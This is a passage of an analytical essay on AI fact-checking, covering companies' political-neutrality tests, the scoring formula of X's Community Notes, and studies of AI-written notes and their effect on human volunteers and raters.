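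An early purchase raised doubts about whether officials would apply the principles evenly. In August 2025 Public Citizen, an advocacy group, and other organisations asked the budget office to bar Grok from federal use, citing the Hitler posts. In September the government's purchasing agency agreed to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents each. The deal was not clearly a breach, because the detailed rules did not exist yet and xAI had already fixed the fault. But officials would probably have been less accepting of a chatbot that had spent a day praising Stalin.

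### Companies grading their own neutrality

AI companies have begun to publish tests of political even-handedness. OpenAI's October 2025 test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scored the answers for five faults, such as stating a personal political opinion or covering only one side. OpenAI reported about 30 percent less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed any political bias.

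The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes and code. If one conversation in 1,000 were political, 0.01 percent of all answers would be 10 percent of the political ones. OpenAI also left web search out of the test. A chatbot has to search to check a recent claim, and its choice of sources may matter more than its tone.

Anthropic published its test in November 2025 and released the materials so that others could repeat it. The test gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and one against it. A grader checked whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (97) and Grok 4 (96) and ahead of GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66).

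Anthropic chose the questions, and Claude was the main grader, so a shared blind spot could have raised Claude's score. Anthropic also had OpenAI's GPT-5 and other Claude models regrade part of the test, and its published results put two competitors ahead of Claude. A different method gives a different order. Hall's respondents saw Grok as the most left-leaning major model in late summer 2025, but Grok scored almost perfectly on Anthropic's test. People reading a single answer notice its conclusion, while a paired test measures only whether the model helps both sides equally well.

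Neither company's test measures whether a verdict is correct. A model could help equally well with essays for and against a tariff and still rate a false figure about imports as true. Matching treatment can even be a fault in a fact-checker, because if one party's claim is true and the other's is false, giving both the same verdict gets one of them wrong.

### Whether users can simply switch

The main reply to these worries is that nobody has to use a particular chatbot. If xAI bends Grok's verdicts, people can ask Gemini or Claude, and a company that becomes known for bending verdicts will lose customers. This argument is serious because Facebook's users could not choose which fact-checker rated a post, and Singaporeans can't choose another minister. Rival systems also make hidden changes easier to find, because a sudden disagreement between them gives people a reason to look for one.

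Competition is best at correcting errors that users notice and mind. Users can't notice evidence that a chatbot was instructed to leave out, and many would not mind a slant towards their own side. Republicans and Democrats on X already tend to ask different bots, and most people in He and colleagues' experiment picked the chatbot that shared their politics when given the choice. If such people switch chatbots again, they may be looking for agreement, and a company could gain customers by supplying it.

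Convenience also keeps people using the same system. Grok replies under the post itself, and Google's summary appears above the search results whether or not the user asked for it. People could compare answers with a second chatbot, but anyone who did that for every claim would be doing much of a fact-checker's work.

Switching to another AI system does not help a person whose post an AI system judges for a platform. Under Meta's programme, a page that lost its advertising income could appeal to the outlet that had rated it, and critics could find out who had paid that outlet. If a platform replaced the outlet with its own model, the same company would write the instructions, give the verdict, set the penalty and hear the appeal.

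## Letting opposed users decide, with AI writing the notes

X's Community Notes uses a formula based on volunteers' ratings, rather than the judgment of company staff or an outside newsroom, to select which corrections appear. The system is an arbiter because every reader sees a displayed note under the post, whether or not the post's author agrees with it. X can change the formula, but it publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation.

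### The formula

A simple majority would let whichever side had more raters decide. X therefore estimates how much of a note's support comes from people who share its outlook and discounts that part. Raters choose "helpful" (scored 1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). As *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out, the model predicts each rating by adding four terms:

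predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The baseline is how favourably people rate notes in general, and leniency is how far one rater departs from it. The positions are points on a single axis of disagreement, which the software learns from past ratings without using data on anyone's politics. In practice the axis is mostly political. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that negative positions go with left-leaning rating habits and positive ones with right-leaning habits.

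When a left-leaning rater likes a left-leaning note, the product of their positions is positive and accounts for some of the approval. The helpfulness term accounts for the rest, and X uses it to decide whether to label the note "helpful". According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), that label requires a helpfulness term of at least 0.40 and a position less than 0.5 from the centre. X also applies some smaller checks. It labels a note "not helpful" if the term is −0.08 or lower, and most other notes stay in the category "needs more ratings".

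Suppose that 80 left-leaning raters all sit at −1 and 20 right-leaning raters at +1, that nobody is unusually lenient, and that the baseline is 0.2. Every left-leaning rater finds Note A helpful and no right-leaning rater does. Three-quarters of each group find Note B helpful. These values reproduce the average ratings exactly:

Note A, left-leaning raters: 0.2 + 0 + 0.30 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1.0

Note A, right-leaning raters: 0.2 + 0 + 0.30 + (1 × −0.5) = 0

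Note B, both groups: 0.2 + 0 + 0.55 + (±1 × 0) = 0.75

| | Approval among all 100 raters | Helpfulness term | Note's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80% | 0.30 | −0.5 | Not shown |
| Note B | 75% | 0.55 | 0 | Shown |

Note A is more popular but fails both thresholds. In this example, the helpfulness term is the average of the two groups' approval rates minus the baseline, so extra left-leaning raters would not help Note A.

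The formula doesn't require equal support. A note liked by all the left-leaning raters and 40 percent of the right-leaning ones would have a helpfulness term of 0.50 and a position of −0.3, and would pass both thresholds. Agreement among "people who usually disagree" can therefore mean support from nearly all of one side and a large minority of the other.

X uses only one axis, to avoid mistaking noise for patterns, and expects to add more as its data grow, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). Until then, the formula can't identify users who are opposed for reasons unrelated to left and right.

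### Why few notes appear

The example leaves out a penalty that holds scores near zero until a note has collected enough ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty has the same effect as about nine extra people rating every note and finding it no better than expected. The table shows what a note that both sides like equally, such as Note B, would need under the example's baseline.

| Ratings received | Average rating needed |
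|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.64 |

Even unanimous approval would not be enough for a note with fewer than nine ratings. Similarly, Miller and colleagues, who are engineers at X, say that a note effectively needs ten ratings. In June 2026, 54 percent of the undecided notes had fewer.

The penalty keeps X from publishing a bad note because a few friends liked it, but it also holds back good notes. Laprevotte rebuilt the main scoring model and found 529,847 notes that had failed only the helpfulness threshold. A third of them had good enough ratings and needed only more ratings like them, which most never got. Among those old enough to follow for six months, 44 percent received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

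X shows about 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta, which adapted X's formula, shows 6 percent. X has used a second scoring model since late 2025 to publish some notes with fewer ratings.

Laprevotte proposes that X also publish any note whose ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes it has already published. On past data, the rule would have added 35,945 notes, which a sample of raters judged about as helpful as those that only X's formula approved. On its own, the rule would have missed a quarter of the notes that X published.

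### What a displayed note does

Displayed notes have a good record on accuracy, at least on subjects with good sources. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97 percent of a sample of notes about Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. They also cite one study in which reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared, and another in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent and roughly doubled the odds that authors deleted them.

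Those effects apply only to posts that got a note, and only after they got it. Laprevotte cites research showing that notes have usually appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement. If a note then halves the remaining 20 percent, it prevents a tenth of the total. That may be why a study of the programme's gradual roll-out, also cited by Laprevotte, found only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation. Professional fact-checkers were hardly quicker. In the 2022 midterms, their median article came four days after a false story first appeared.

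People trust notes more than bare warning labels, largely because notes explain what is wrong with the post. The formula also ensures that some raters from each camp have approved the note. But those raters are self-selected volunteers, and the public may not regard them as its representatives. In Martel's survey, people saw lay juries as being as legitimate as experts only when the juries were large, informed and able to discuss the case, and Community Notes guarantees none of these conditions.

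A displayed note can also disappear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that 30.2 percent of displayed notes later lost their helpful status, partly because ratings became more polarised once the notes were public. Some of these losses may be organised. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner had posted a baseless claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting it became visible after about three hours. The owner asked subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and within about a day it was gone. Reporters found at least 20 similar appeals from this channel and another. They can't prove that the appeal caused the note's removal, since nearly a third of displayed notes lose their status anyway.

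### How AI writers get in

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (June 2025) proposed that both people and language models submit notes, but that only people decide which ones to show. X engineers helped develop the proposal, and the company put it into practice that September.

A new AI writer has to pass tests on 50 notes before volunteers see its work. At least 95 percent of the notes must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass a check for abuse. Another model also predicts whether raters will find them helpful. X then sets a daily limit that rises with the writer's net success rate, which is the share of its notes that X shows minus the share that raters reject. A writer at 10 percent may submit 50 notes a day, and one at 20 percent may submit 500. Human volunteers average about 1 percent on a similar measure, so an AI writer has to do better than the average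 volunteer to operate at scale.

X gives the AI writers lists of posts, based partly on requests from users. A post can also reach them when enough people ask Grok whether it is true.

The AI share of displayed notes rose quickly.

| Period | AI-written share of displayed notes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 5–10% (eight accounts) | CJR |
| December 2025 | 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | About 18% | Indicator |
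| May 2026 | 50.3% (eight accounts) | Indicator |
| June 2026 | 52% (X's own writer alone) | Miller and colleagues |

The autumn figure comes from CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). The winter figures and the count for the first three weeks of May come from Indicator. Authorship in the programme was already concentrated. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the top 1 percent of authors had written 36 percent of all helpful notes since the start of 2024. But those authors were thousands of separate people, while X's own writer is one system owned by the company that runs the platform.

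### Three months of AI notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, then GPT-5-mini decided whether each post deserved a note and, if so, wrote one. It wrote no note for 29 percent of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and for 7 percent because there was too little evidence. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Volunteers had written 1,332 notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker compared the two sets of notes using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

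| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Shown by X | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Labelled "not helpful" by X | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Favourable raters who praised the sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Critical raters who found the note argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Critical raters who found the note unnecessary | 36.6% | 25.7% |

X showed the AI notes less often even though people rated them better. The AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI notes. Later notes collected fewer ratings, which, together with the penalty, made X less likely to show them.

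To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 for helpfulness and the human notes 0.18. The difference in how many would have been shown was not statistically significant. When people rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, they rated the two equally 71 percent of the time, the AI note higher 15.8 percent of the time, and the human note higher 13.2 percent of the time.

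Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better than human ones across the political spectrum, but the advantage was much smaller among right-leaning raters. They scored the AI notes only about 0.01 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.10 higher among centrist and left-leaning raters. One possible reason is the choice of sources. The AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes and the BBC in 4.2 percent, compared with 1.6 and 1.1 percent for the volunteers, who linked much more often to posts on X.

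R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports a much larger gap between AI and human notes, but the two groups wrote about different posts. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 18.0 percent of the notes from 24 AI accounts and 8.9 percent of human notes. On the flagged posts in Li and Bakker's study, X also displayed 18 percent of the human notes, so the choice of posts could explain most of R Street's gap.

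Both studies found that AI writers correct things that don't need correcting. R Street describes a note that accurately gave the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. Another note pointed out that a public figure was in Germany, when the post was about what had been said at a conference there. Human fact-checkers differ in that they check too few claims and are unlikely to spend time on a meme. X's rules may encourage unnecessary corrections, because an AI writer can submit a note only if it calls the post misleading.

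Raters catch many of the worse errors. CJR found AI notes claiming that Donald Trump was a private citizen in the autumn of 2025, and volunteers kept them from appearing. A rejected note can still do damage. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note saying that a new MSNBC video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. X never displayed the note to the public, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post that he later deleted.

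### What happened to the volunteers

Submissions to Community Notes fell when the Grok bot launched, six months before AI writers joined, but that could have been a coincidence. To check, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before the launch to project how the programme would have developed without Grok. Indicator reports that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection in the three months after the launch.

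Three months is a short period from which to infer a trend, and other things were changing as well. The programme contracted during 2025, but Indicator found that the number of people writing notes in Japanese grew by 8 percent. If Grok alone had driven volunteers away, that number would probably have fallen too.

Bobek's team checked 69,157 individual posts from the same period that people had asked Grok about, and found that only 4.9 percent received any note. Among posts where the user wanted something verified, about 10 percent received a note and 2.2 percent got a visible one. Both shares were higher in the early 2026 sample from *Fact-check?*. AI writers may account for some of that increase, though the two samples differ.

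Bobek and colleagues found that for 85.7 percent of the posts that eventually got a visible note, users had asked Grok about the post before the note appeared. The median note appeared 21 hours after the post.

Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between the number of questions to Grok about a post and the chance of a note request or a visible note, after allowing for the post's popularity and other features. This suggests that volunteers weren't skipping particular posts because Grok had dealt with them. It doesn't contradict Zhou and Hou, since a volunteer who finds Grok good enough may stop taking part altogether.

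AI writers seem to have had a smaller effect on volunteers at first. R Street found that people kept writing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026. The effect since then is less clear. By September 2026, X was showing 86 percent more notes a day than a year earlier. If people wrote at most 48 percent of them, as in June, the number of displayed human notes had fallen by about a tenth.

Miller and colleagues offer a more optimistic interpretation. No person had proposed a note on 42 percent of the posts with a displayed note, which they take to mean that volunteers were content with what the AI had written. Only people had proposed notes on another 30 percent. Some volunteers may have been content, but others may have seen no point in competing with a system that is first to propose a note on 60 percent of the posts where both it and other writers propose notes.

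Raters are the scarcer resource. X's AI writer produces more than half of the displayed notes using only 22 percent of all ratings, partly because it deletes its own notes when early ratings look bad, sometimes after only three. This saves volunteers' time, but three or four early raters can get a note deleted before anyone from the other side has seen it.

### Whether agreement between opponents is evidence of truth

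Community Notes partly answers Uscinski's objection about fact-checkers with shared politics, since it relies on agreement among people whose politics differ. A user's approval of a note is most informative when the note reflects badly on that user's own side.

Suppose that half of all proposed notes are accurate, and treat each camp as a single judge. A camp approves 90 percent of the notes against its opponents, whether or not they are accurate. It approves 60 percent of the accurate notes against its own side and 10 percent of the inaccurate ones. Then:

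accurate notes that both camps approve: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

inaccurate notes that both camps approve: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

share of approved notes that are accurate: 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.09) = 86 percent

Approval from both camps raises the chance that a note is accurate from 50 to 86 percent. All of the increase comes from the approval of the camp that the note criticises, because the other camp would have approved the note whether or not it was accurate.

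This works only if the two camps make different mistakes. If both believe the same myth, they will approve a note that repeats it and reject one that corrects it. Raters are also asked whether a note is helpful, which depends on tone and clarity as well as accuracy. X trains its AI writer on notes that people found helpful, then filters the drafts with models that predict what raters will like. A writer built this way will learn to sound neutral and cite respectable sources. That will usually make its notes more accurate, but it will also make wrong notes more likely to be approved if they are polite and well sourced. So far, raters don't seem to notice more errors in AI notes than in human ones. In Li and Bakker's test, 24.0 percent of critical raters called the AI notes incorrect and 22.6 percent called the human notes incorrect, a difference that could be due to chance.

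The calculation changes if raters consult AI themselves. Suppose the criticised camp asks the same model that wrote the note and follows its answer, and the model rates 95 percent of its own notes as accurate, whether or not they are. The camp's approval then no longer helps distinguish accurate notes from inaccurate ones, and the share of approved notes that are accurate falls back to 50 percent. If the camp does this half of the time, the share is about 60 percent. Yet X would record more agreement between opponents than before.

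Nobody has measured how many raters check notes with Grok, but some of the conditions for a feedback loop exist. X's AI note writer runs on versions of Grok, which also answers questions under the same posts. Volunteers already use Grok as a source, and 2.6 percent of the human-written notes in Li and Bakker's sample linked to it. Grok also cites displayed notes, as it did over the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport. An error could therefore pass from Grok into a note, be approved by raters who had checked the note with Grok, and then be cited by Grok as evidence.

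X has also begun to let raters help write the notes they judge. In Collaborative Notes, described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), an AI system drafts a note, raters score it and suggest changes, and the system revises it. This should improve the notes, because raters may know things that the model missed, but a rater whose suggestion has been adopted is no longer an independent judge of the note.

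X tells raters when AI wrote a note, which at least lets them be wary. It could also ask them whether they used a chatbot to check the note, and which one. Since all the notes are public, outsiders could have professionals of differing politics audit a random sample of the displayed AI notes. The study that found 97 percent of vaccine notes accurate dates from 2024, before X let AI write notes.
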